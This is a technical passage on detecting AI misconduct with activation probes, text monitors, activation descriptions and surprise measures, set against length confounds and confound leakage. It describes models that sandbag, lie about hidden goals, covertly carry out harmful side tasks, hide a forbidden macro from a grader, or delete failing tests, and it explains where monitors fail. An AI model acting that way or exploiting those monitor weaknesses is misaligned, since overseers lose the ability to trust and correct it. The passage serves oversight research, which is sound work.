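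A difference in length is more likely to be a confounder if one could predict it from the customer's request, before the agent does anything, and more likely to be a symptom if it appears only after the agent has made a mistake. The researcher could also compare all runs after the same number of steps, so that total length doesn't directly affect the score.

Whether to remove length also depends on what the detector is for. An operator who only wants to decide which runs to review can use length in either case, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same, but a researcher who wants to know whether activations reveal the failure itself needs to separate the failure from length.

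A fall in AUROC after regressing out length doesn't prove that a detector was using length. Suppose a detector responds only to failure, with scores that follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, and that 80% of long runs and 20% of short runs fail. Regressing length out over all runs lowers its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79, because long runs fail more often and the regression therefore subtracts part of the difference between failed and successful runs. Fitting the regression only on successful runs would avoid this loss, because the score doesn't depend on length among those runs and there would be nothing to subtract.

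This effect explains little of the fall in the agent study, where length was a much weaker indicator of failure. A similar calculation with the study's numbers lowers the AUROC only from 0.787 to about 0.78. The internal score must therefore also have varied with length among runs with the same outcome.

One possible reason is that each run is scored by its largest step distance, and a longer run has more chances to produce a high one. If step scores were independent and followed a standard bell curve, the largest of 5 would average 1.16 and the largest of 20 would average 1.87. Averaging the steps avoids this. It lowered the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.762 on the set of 165 runs, and from 0.810 to 0.651 on another set of 150. The larger drop could mean that length had inflated the score, or that a single unusual step contained most of the signal and averaging diluted it.

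### How the removal can go wrong

An analyst who fits the regression on the test data uses information that a deployed monitor wouldn't have. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared ways to fit the regression when predicting a person's sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age. Fitting it only on the training data gave a better estimate of performance on new data than fitting it on all the data.

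With one nuisance variable and hundreds of cases, the difference is usually small. But with 50 irrelevant variables and 200 test cases, a regression fitted on those cases would remove about a quarter of any signal by chance. Naagarajan and Streif fitted their regression on all 660 runs, but with a single variable, so overfitting is unlikely to matter. However, about 90% of the runs were failures, so the fitted line mostly describes how the score varies with length when the agent fails.

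A linear regression can also fail to remove the effect of a nuisance variable. Suppose a component is high for very short and very long texts and low for medium ones. The best straight line may be flat, so the regression removes nothing, and a nonlinear probe can still distinguish medium lengths from extreme ones. The analyst could also regress on the square of length, or use separate length bands. But if length is a symptom of the anomaly, this stronger predictor will also remove more of the evidence.

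Removing a nuisance variable from a feature can add information about the label. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) explain how in *Confound-leakage*. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and equals 1 in 50% of long texts and 52% of short ones. Regressing out the length group subtracts each group's average, leaving values of -0.50 and 0.50 for long texts, and -0.52 and 0.48 for short ones. The original feature was almost unrelated to length, but a decision tree can now identify the length group from a single value. If length is related to the label, the tree can use it to predict the label.

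Hamdan and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by using the label itself as the nuisance variable. In data on bank customers, removing the label from the features raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. They then shuffled the features to destroy any real information about the label. Removal still raised the AUROC, from 0.48 to 0.99, so the removal itself must have added the information.

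The effect also occurred with an ordinary nuisance variable. A model that diagnosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech had an AUROC of 0.71, which rose to 0.86 after the researchers removed age, sex, education and depression. When they removed only depression, the AUROC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they also shuffled the features. Fitting the regression only on healthy people didn't prevent the leakage, so fitting only on a trusted set may not prevent it either. The researchers found no leakage with linear models, but all four types of nonlinear model they tested were susceptible on some datasets.

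Sparse autoencoder features could be especially vulnerable, because most of them are exactly zero on a typical input. If an analyst regresses length out of such a feature, each zero becomes the negative of the regression's prediction, which depends only on length. A nonlinear probe could then recover the length from features that had been inactive.

If a probe's AUROC rises after nuisance variables are removed, the subtraction may have uncovered a signal, or it may have leaked the nuisance variables into the features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found slightly better predictions with sex, age and education removed than with them left in, and attributed the improvement to leakage.

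Hamdan and colleagues recommend checking for leaks by shuffling the features, repeating the removal and training the model again. Performance above chance indicates a leak, though a leak can exist without it. In one of their simulations, removal raised the R² from 0.29 to 0.42 although the feature and the label were related only through the nuisance. Ordinary shuffling didn't reveal the leak because it destroyed the relationship between feature and nuisance that caused the leak. Shuffling only within each nuisance group preserved that relationship, and the same rise appeared.

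## What activations reveal beyond the visible text

A detector can exploit properties of a transcript other than its length. A stricter test uses the whole transcript as the predictor and measures what an activation monitor adds for someone who has already read the text.

In principle, activations add nothing for a reader with the complete text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power, because that reader could recompute every activation. Real readers lack some of these. They may not see the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the conversation) or the model's written reasoning. They may see all the text but not know what the model learned in training. Or they may have all the evidence but fail to work out what it implies. A probe that reads activations can outperform a text monitor for any of these reasons, so we can't interpret its advantage without knowing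 which ones apply.

### Deleting the telling words

The most direct control is to remove the text that reveals a behaviour and check whether the probe still detects it. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval did this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*. Filtering out revealing text, including system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

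On models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 when textual evidence was available.

Probes for other properties have shown similar weaknesses. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes were still responding to something, but usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that linear probes for a model's awareness of being tested respond mostly to the standard layout of benchmark questions.

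A fall in AUROC after deletion can be hard to interpret. If an analyst drops only the activations at the tokens that reveal the behaviour, later activations may still contain the same information, because attention has already copied it forward. Deleting the text and rerunning the model may remove the behaviour itself. Without an instruction to underperform, for example, the model may perform normally, and a good detector should then find nothing.

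Training the behaviour into the weights avoids this problem, but a model may learn the behaviour without knowingly deceiving. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of publicly available models with trained-in hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. If the models in the sandbagging test were likewise not knowingly deceiving, an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, would be the correct result for a detector of knowing deception.

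### The same statement under different instructions

Researchers can also give the model the same reply in honest and dishonest conditions, rather than deleting text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trains probes this way. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They leave out the activations at the last five tokens, so for a statement about the blue whale, the probe gets activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the words that make the statement true or false.

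The probe therefore can't use the content of the reply to separate the two conditions. It can still use the instruction, because attention carries information from the system prompt into later activations. Anyone who read that prompt could label every example correctly.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the other three factors together explained about 6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But intent and instruction always go together in the training data, so it can't show which of them a probe has learned.

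The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of replies that the model had written itself. The standard pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the AUROC was 0.374, meaning the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this required seeing the results first. The pair they chose in advance, using separate examples, averaged 0.721.

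### The gain over a text monitor

Researchers can also keep all the text and measure how much a monitor gains from the model's internals. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) define this gain as the performance of a monitor with access to probe scores minus that of one without.

We can't tell from a probe's AUROC alone whether the probe would improve a text monitor. Suppose the text monitor has an AUROC of 0.92 and the probe has an AUROC of 0.76. If their errors are independent and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best combination of the two has an AUROC of 0.94. At a 1% false alarm rate, it catches 46% of deceptive replies, compared with 37% for the text monitor alone. But if the probe's score reflects only information already in the text monitor's score, the combination is no better than the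 text monitor, even though the probe's AUROC is still 0.76.

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the text monitor, along with an existing set of deception probes. The five datasets included insider trading, sandbagging, and code with hidden backdoors. The researchers describe the gains as "weak but encouraging". Giving Claude the probe scores generally helped, but it did better without them on the backdoored code.

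Averaging the probe's score over the whole reply was the best way to use it alone, and gave an average AUROC of 0.94. A detector that good should help a lot, unless most of what it detects is already visible in the text. Parrack and colleagues also found that the probes were good at identifying deceptive replies but poor at locating the deceptive statement within them. The probes may have been responding to something that affects the whole reply, such as an instruction to deceive.

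How much a model's internals add also depends on how much of the model's text the monitor can read. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. A text monitor that could read the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favours the text monitor because the researchers kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed.

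However, written reasoning can become less revealing. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point to numerous cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on this reasoning while training their most advanced models. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out whatever is penalised. A probe would then add more to a text monitor, even if the probe itself had not improved.

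### Training probes on a wider range of lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less useful to monitors, so they compare probes with text monitors that can't read the reasoning. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each label records whether the model's final reply contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript, so the text alone determines nearly all of the training labels. In a deceptive transcript, for example, a model might give a false answer and then say yes when the user asks whether it was accurate. The researchers balanced the numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts and controlled for transcript length and number of messages.

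The comparison covered four kinds of probe, all of which use activations from six layers. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes at a single token. The axial probe, which has the fewest built-in assumptions, is a small transformer that combines activations across layers and across the tokens of the final exchange. Another probe, EFC, also covers the whole exchange and measures how different components of the activations vary together.

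To monitor an agent, the researchers add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction cancels anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally and leaves any difference in how the model represents the true and false answers.

The tests used two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to also complete a harmful side task. The table compares the EFC probe with text monitors on the same BashArena steps. A step counts as caught if the detector flags it and it falls at or after the start of the side task.

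| Agent | Text monitor | AUROC, text | AUROC, probe | Caught at 1% false alarms, text | Caught at 1% false alarms, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | The same model as the agent | 0.957 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
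| Kimi K3 | The same model as the agent | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

The AUROCs are close, but the probe catches many more harmful steps at a low false alarm rate, which matters more when such steps are rare. The probe's advantage was less consistent on SHADE-Arena. When the agent was Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the harmful steps and the best probe caught 64.5%.

The text monitors could read the user's request and the agent's messages and actions, but not its system prompt, which contained the secret instruction. The agent computed the activations used by the probes with that instruction in its prompt. The probes must have done more than detect the instruction, because it was also present in the steps before the side task began, which the researchers counted as normal. But a probe could benefit from the agent comparing its actions with the instruction, while a text monitor had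 to guess what the side task might be. Some of the gain may therefore come from text that the monitors weren't shown. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training would have no such instruction in its prompt.

### Lies that the text cannot settle

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where, by their definition, the transcript alone doesn't determine whether a statement is a lie. In one test, models from Chinese developers answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers and judging whether they were false, so the text was enough for a reader with the right knowledge. The probes would be useful to someone whose only text monitor was censored in the same way as the model.

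In another test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then changed its answer because of a hint. The axial probe did very well on all but the smaller models. But a capable model's consistent answer is usually correct, so a reader who knew the right answers could probably have guessed most of the labels.

Hidden goals are a better test, because the same denial can be false for one model and true for another. In one experiment, two models denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

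They also trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model had no such goal for free-tier customers, and the two cases differed by only one line of the system prompt. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers to other questions, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials, which were lies, and 2% of the free-tier denials, which were true. The free-tier denials still tended to score higher than honest answers to other questions (AUROC 0.745), so the score must also respond to something besides whether the model is currently lying, perhaps the subject of Bird Labs itself.

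Across eight models with hidden goals, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.91. The researchers got the same median by asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing its probabilities for "No" and "Yes". At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies and this simpler measure caught 39%. Neither signal is visible in the transcript, but the simpler one needs only the model's output probabilities. The simpler measure might fail on a model trained to also lie about its truthfulness, and such training could affect the probe too.

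### How far the results conflict

Seven of those eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75. The axial probe reached 0.94 on the same kind of comparison. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the medians at the deeper layers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. Even with the larger training set, these simple probes did much worse than the axial probe. The remaining gap could come from the training data, the questions or other differences between the studies.

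The 0.94 is not evidence that the probe catches unspoken deception, because the models' written reasoning was still in the context and stated the hidden goal. The median of 0.91 is more relevant because the researchers had removed the reasoning.

The studies agree more closely on sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did worst on a model that deliberately fails maths questions in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the model answering a maths question. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval found a similar rise, from 0.51 without textual evidence to 0.89 with it.

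Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until its own behaviour is in the context. They also used a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which also did worse on this model than on the others. But a text monitor could also use a wrong maths answer followed by a denial as evidence. We can't tell from the experiment whether the example made the model aware that it was lying or merely gave the probe something to detect in the text.

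Much of the apparent conflict comes from testing different things. *Telling FIBS* looks for statements that a model believes to be false, and often asks it directly about them. A biased or sandbagging model may never make such a statement, so linear probes can fail to detect bias or sandbagging even though larger probes succeed on direct denials. The results for Bird Labs and for the pair of matching denials show that activations can reveal something the visible text does not, but they don't show that a probe will find every hidden behaviour or beat a text monitor that can read everything the model read and wrote.

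### When truth and instructions agree

A probe's labels can be ambiguous even when every label is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then asks for it, claiming to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
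|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the secret bit always equals the required answer, so a probe trained only on those rows gets the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival rows, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the required answer must add up to 1.

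Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the test. A probe trained on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival cases, but a probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still linearly readable, so the first probe's low score isn't enough to conclude that the model had stopped representing it. The prompt contains the truth, however, so the second probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many examples as well as labelled rival cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

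Good performance on honest cases doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu trained one probe on ally cases under a particular system prompt and another on ally cases under a reference prompt. Both scored perfectly on new ally cases under the first prompt. On the rival cases, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. A developer who had only honest examples could not have known which probe to trust.

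The trusted set in most anomaly detection has this limitation because it contains only normal behaviour by design. The limitation could also explain results such as Natarajan and colleagues' AUROC of 0.374, although Jayabahu did not test that case.

These probes also cannot distinguish lies from honest answers to the same prompt, because they read the activation at the last prompt token, which the prompt and the weights fix before the model answers. If a model lies in 30% of the answers it samples from a prompt, a probe gives the lies and the honest answers the same score, so its AUROC within that prompt is exactly 0.5. At best, the probe can estimate how likely a lie is.

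Before the model answers, a researcher can't keep the text and the model fixed while varying the behaviour. Changing the prompt changes the text too, and waiting for the answer adds text that may differ between lies and honest answers. The remaining option is to give the same text to models with different weights, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with the two denials. Even then, the models may differ in other ways that a probe could detect.

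### Concepts the task does not call for

The methods so far each look for one property, such as deception. Anomalous concept detection, proposed in 2024, instead compares everything active inside the model with what its visible task should require. A sparse autoencoder lists the model's active features. A person or another AI system then compares this list with a description of the task and flags any concept that doesn't belong. For an assistant booking a holiday, features for aeroplanes and passports would be expected, but features for bioweapons would be suspicious.

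Here the task description acts as the predictor, and the residual is a list of unexpected concepts instead of a vector. The method works without examples of bad behaviour, but someone has to decide which concepts are relevant. A system that protects people from disease, for example, might have good reason to represent bioweapons. A concept may also be active only because the prompt mentions it.

In the case of the coding agent that deleted a test file, thoughts about a grader may seem normal if the reviewer expects anything related to software testing. They will stand out if the reviewer expects only concepts needed to repair the code, but so will many harmless thoughts.

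The proposal included a harmless test in which a hidden instruction would tell a chat model to end each answer with a related fact about an animal. An answer about rainbows, for instance, might end with the colours that butterflies can see. The monitor would have to flag features for animals before the first word of the fact appeared, without using activations from the instruction. A successful test would not show whether the method works on a model trained to avoid it. Such a model might learn to pursue a hidden aim using only concepts that fit its visible task.

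### Putting activations into words

A list of features is limited to the concepts an autoencoder has learned. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations in ordinary language instead. They train two copies of a language model together. One, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

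The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, so that the descriptions would start out readable. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The trained systems explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions therefore act as a predictor, and the other 20 to 40% is a residual that may contain something they left out.

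An analyst can compare descriptions of a model's activations with the visible transcript. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the visible text never mentioned.

The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token mentioned a test. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text. Because one description is enough to flag a response, even rare errors could inflate these rates. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake and the mistakes were independent,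 the method would flag 39% of responses.

Nobody can check these results against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more like real use either lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. Pushing the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. These tests suggest that the descriptions track something real, but they don't show that a rate of 20% means the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time.

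The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one might name a particular Korean historical source when the text is only about Korean historical records in general. Claims were more often correct when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several tokens. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. An analyst might first use a detector that needs less compute to choose which tokens to describe.

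Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that accurate reconstruction can't show that descriptions are useful to a monitor. If the verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but anyone reading the descriptions would be badly misled.

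To measure usefulness directly, Denamganaï gave monitors one true account of a conversation along with false versions in which one or two claims had been changed. The score is a monitor's improvement over one given shuffled evidence, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If monitors chose correctly 25% of the time with shuffled evidence and 40% of the time with real evidence, they would gain 15 of a possible 75 points, for a score of 20%.

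A language model that read the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, it gained 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that themes are more reliable than details. A suspicion of being tested may be a broad enough theme to appear in a description even if the details are wrong.

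The transcript was bound to do well in that test because it contained enough information to determine which account was true. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. The correct label came from rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of that information. A probe may therefore reveal more than a verbal description if an analyst already knows what to ask and can label some examples.

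## Monitors that measure surprise

A surprise monitor compares what happened with the probabilities a model assigned beforehand. It needs no labels or description of the task. A language model already computes such probabilities for every token it writes, so collecting the signal takes little extra computation.

Surprisal alone is a poor way to detect anomalies, because some positions in ordinary text are hard to predict. Hundreds of names could follow "My neighbour is called", so even the right one has a high surprisal. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several short texts by perplexity, which rises with average surprisal. A repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest.

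Entropy measures how uncertain a position was. If the model gives each possible token i the probability pᵢ, and the token that occurs has probability p, then in bits

surprisal S = -log₂ p

entropy H = -Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy (H) is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. Subtracting it from the surprisal of the token that appears (S) gives the excess surprise, S - H. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. If the entropy at that position was 6 bits, the excess is only 0.64 bits. If the entropy was 0.5 bits, the excess is 6.14 bits, and the token is worth examining.

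Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal corrects for the average but not the spread. Subtracting a mean from an activation has the same limitation. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among 2,048 others. The entropy is 6.5 bits, but the surprisal is either 1 bit or 12, so half the time it exceeds the entropy by 5.5 bits. If the model had spread its probability evenly over about 90 tokens, the entropy would be the same, but the excess would be about zero for each of those tokens. One remedy is to divide the excess by the predicted spread. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does this for robots. It forecasts the next state as a mean and a standard deviation, then divides the error by the standard deviation.

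Excess surprise, which is surprisal minus entropy, averages zero only if the system samples tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. Many systems pick the more likely tokens more often than that. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the system always picks the first, the surprisal is 0.51 bits and the entropy is 0.88 bits, so the excess is −0.37 bits every time. An analyst therefore has to measure the normal range under the sampling settings the monitored system uses.

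### How models react to text they did not write

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for these quantities inside models and studied how they change when a model reads its own writing. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Chat answers and web text differ in many ways, so the study also ran five chat models on their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The original pretrained version of Llama showed almost no difference.

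A monitor should therefore be able to detect inserted text easily in a large chat model's answers. When the entropy is close to zero, almost any token the model would not have chosen has a large excess surprise.

To find internal representations, the researchers grouped activations into narrow ranges of the latest token's surprisal and averaged each group. They did the same for entropy, excess surprise and several related quantities. The averages for each quantity formed an ordered curve, so the activations carry information about all of them. But the curves for a model's own text and for other text lay in nearly perpendicular directions, even when the researchers kept the model and chat format fixed and only swapped in another model's answers. A surprise probe trained on web pages might therefore fail on the answers it is meant to monitor.

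Pushing activations towards the high-surprise end of the curve raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and pushing them towards the low-surprise end reduced it. Pushing activations along the entropy curve changed the output's entropy by at most 0.06 nats, although the curve covered a range of 0.93 nats. The model seems to use its representation of surprise, whereas its representation of entropy can be read from the activations but has little effect on the output.

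A surprising token raises the entropy at the next position, which is a problem for excess surprise because the expected value adapts to an anomaly within a single token. G. and Lindsey found that the relative change in entropy was roughly linear in (S - H)/H, where S is the token's surprisal and H is the entropy at its position. Suppose the slope is 0.2, the entropy is 1 bit and a token has a surprisal of 6 bits. The entropy then doubles to 2 bits, so a second token with the same surprisal has an excess of 4 bits instead of 5.

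While 19 models answered factual questions, *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "canoe". Over the eight tokens after each replacement, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an undisturbed answer. Entropy rose more than surprisal in every model, by 0.16 to 0.92 nats, so excess surprise fell. This is partly because the models always wrote their most probable token. Still, a monitor based on excess surprise would have to catch the replacement word itself, because the tokens after it would have lower excess surprise than usual.

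Asking a model whether its text was altered can't replace measuring its surprise. Some models often remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned a substitution. Llama 3.1 70B did better in G. and Lindsey's tests, where a system prompt warned it that researchers might have written the start of its answer. Its verdicts depended on comparing the answer with a topic stored in its activations on the user's prompt. Altering only the part of this signal in the surprise and entropy directions didn't change the verdict. A model's report about tampering can therefore disagree with its internal surprise.

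G. and Lindsey did not build a monitor, and they used simple prompts without tools. An agent's context mixes its own writing with files and search results, so its surprise may rise whenever a tool returns something new.

### Forecasting internal states

An analyst could apply the same idea to activations by training a second network on trusted runs to predict each activation from the earlier ones. A prediction error much larger than is normal at similar points would trigger a warning.

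Using this method to detect misconduct in language models still appears to be only a proposal. The forecaster would also have to be limited in what it can compute. With unlimited capacity and a copy of the model, it could compute the activation that each possible next token would produce. Its surprise at the real activation would then equal the surprisal of the token, and the activations would add no information beyond the token itself. An activation forecaster is useful only if it has learned how normal processing continues and predicts poorly when the processing is different.

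A test on an artificial signal shows that this can work in principle. *Reservoir computing from collective dynamics of active colloidal oscillators* (2026) trained a forecaster on a signal whose present value depends on its past. To create hidden anomalies, the researchers made the signal skip ahead to a later point with the same value and slope. The mean, variance and short-range correlations stayed the same, but the forecast error rose briefly at each skip. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90.

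*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) finds that a traffic forecaster's errors switch between a low mode and a high mode even when nothing unusual is happening. Its monitor estimates the current mode and compares each error with what is normal for that mode. A monitor for a language model might need a similar adjustment when the model moves from routine code to a difficult proof.

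Generative models of activations are the closest existing tool. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layers of Llama models. Training mixes an activation h with random noise e:

mixture = (1 - t)h + te

The diffusion model receives the mixture and t, a number between 0 and 1, and learns to predict e - h. The activations it generates are very hard to tell from real ones. Each 60-fold increase in training compute halves the gap between its loss and the estimated minimum.

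Luo and colleagues used these models to steer language models and to find interpretable features. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) later applied the method to protein models for similar purposes. Luo and colleagues only suggest that a high loss might flag anomalous activations. Because their model treats each token separately, it would work as a more detailed measure of distance from trusted activations, not as a forecaster. More detailed descriptions of normal activations did not help in EleutherAI's tests.

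### A world model that forecasts its own states

Surprise over internal states has been properly tested in robotics, where some models already contain a forecaster. *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) studied LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its encoder turns an image of a scene into a vector called an embedding, and its predictor forecasts the next embedding from the current one and the chosen action. A planner compares many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's embedding.

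The model had two simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) and moving between two rooms (TwoRoom). It succeeded in 88% of Push-T attempts and 84% of TwoRoom attempts when the goal was 25 steps away, but these rates fell to 19% and 35% when the goal was 75 steps away. The table gives the AUROC of five signals for telling failures from successes.

| Signal | What it compares | Push-T, near | TwoRoom, near | Push-T, far | TwoRoom, far |
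|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The current activation and its best rebuild from a dictionary fitted on expert runs | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.776 |
| Embedding surprise | The predicted next embedding and the real one | 0.876 | 0.756 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| Centroid surprise | The predictor's centroids at those two embeddings | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| Goal distance | The plan's predicted final embedding and the goal | 0.782 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
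| Goal features | Sparse features of the current centroids and of the goal's | 0.681 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.978 |

A centroid here is the gradient of the sum of a component's outputs with respect to its input. It describes how the component would respond to small changes in that input. Two similar embeddings can have different centroids.

Both kinds of surprise beat reconstruction error in every column, so forecasting the next state from the current one was more useful than checking whether a state resembled those in expert runs. Goal distance beat both kinds of surprise in three of the four columns, although the margins for far goals were about as large as the variation between repeated experiments. It probably did well because the planner often couldn't find any sequence of actions that it predicted would reach the goal, and a failure that the planner has already predicted causes no surprise.

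Walker and colleagues also built a check that runs before the first action, so it can't use surprise. It tests whether the predictor's centroids are aligned with the planned goal. They set its threshold using only near goals and no labelled failures. Among far goals, it flagged 29% of Push-T attempts, all of which would have failed, and 50% of TwoRoom attempts, about 96% of which would have failed. Giving the flagged attempts a closer goal raised the overall success rate to 26% on Push-T and 48% on TwoRoom. Giving closer goals to the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it only to 23% and 38%.

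These results come from one family of models and two tasks, and the failures were planning failures. The results don't show whether forecast error would reveal deliberate misconduct.

Forecast errors can also come from harmless changes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's surprise rises when an object jumps to another place, which no action could cause. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares such jumps with a harmless change of colour. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's surprise at the jump was only 1.3 times its surprise at the colour change. The ratio was 7.5 for Fork-JEPA, a better predictor, because it had learned more about which changes an action can cause.

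Adding up surprise over a whole scene hides such differences. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that a high total may come from something unrelated to the event being tested. A total over a long transcript has the same problem.

### Which model supplies the probabilities

An agent's own model usually gives a high probability to what the agent has already planned. Suppose a coding agent takes three actions, each in a different situation. The table shows the probability that the agent's own model and a separate reference model each gave to every action beforehand.

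| Action | Probability, agent | Surprisal, agent | Probability, reference | Surprisal, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests again | 0.5 | 1.0 bit | 0.4 | 1.3 bits |
| Deletes a failing test | 0.8 | 0.3 bits | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
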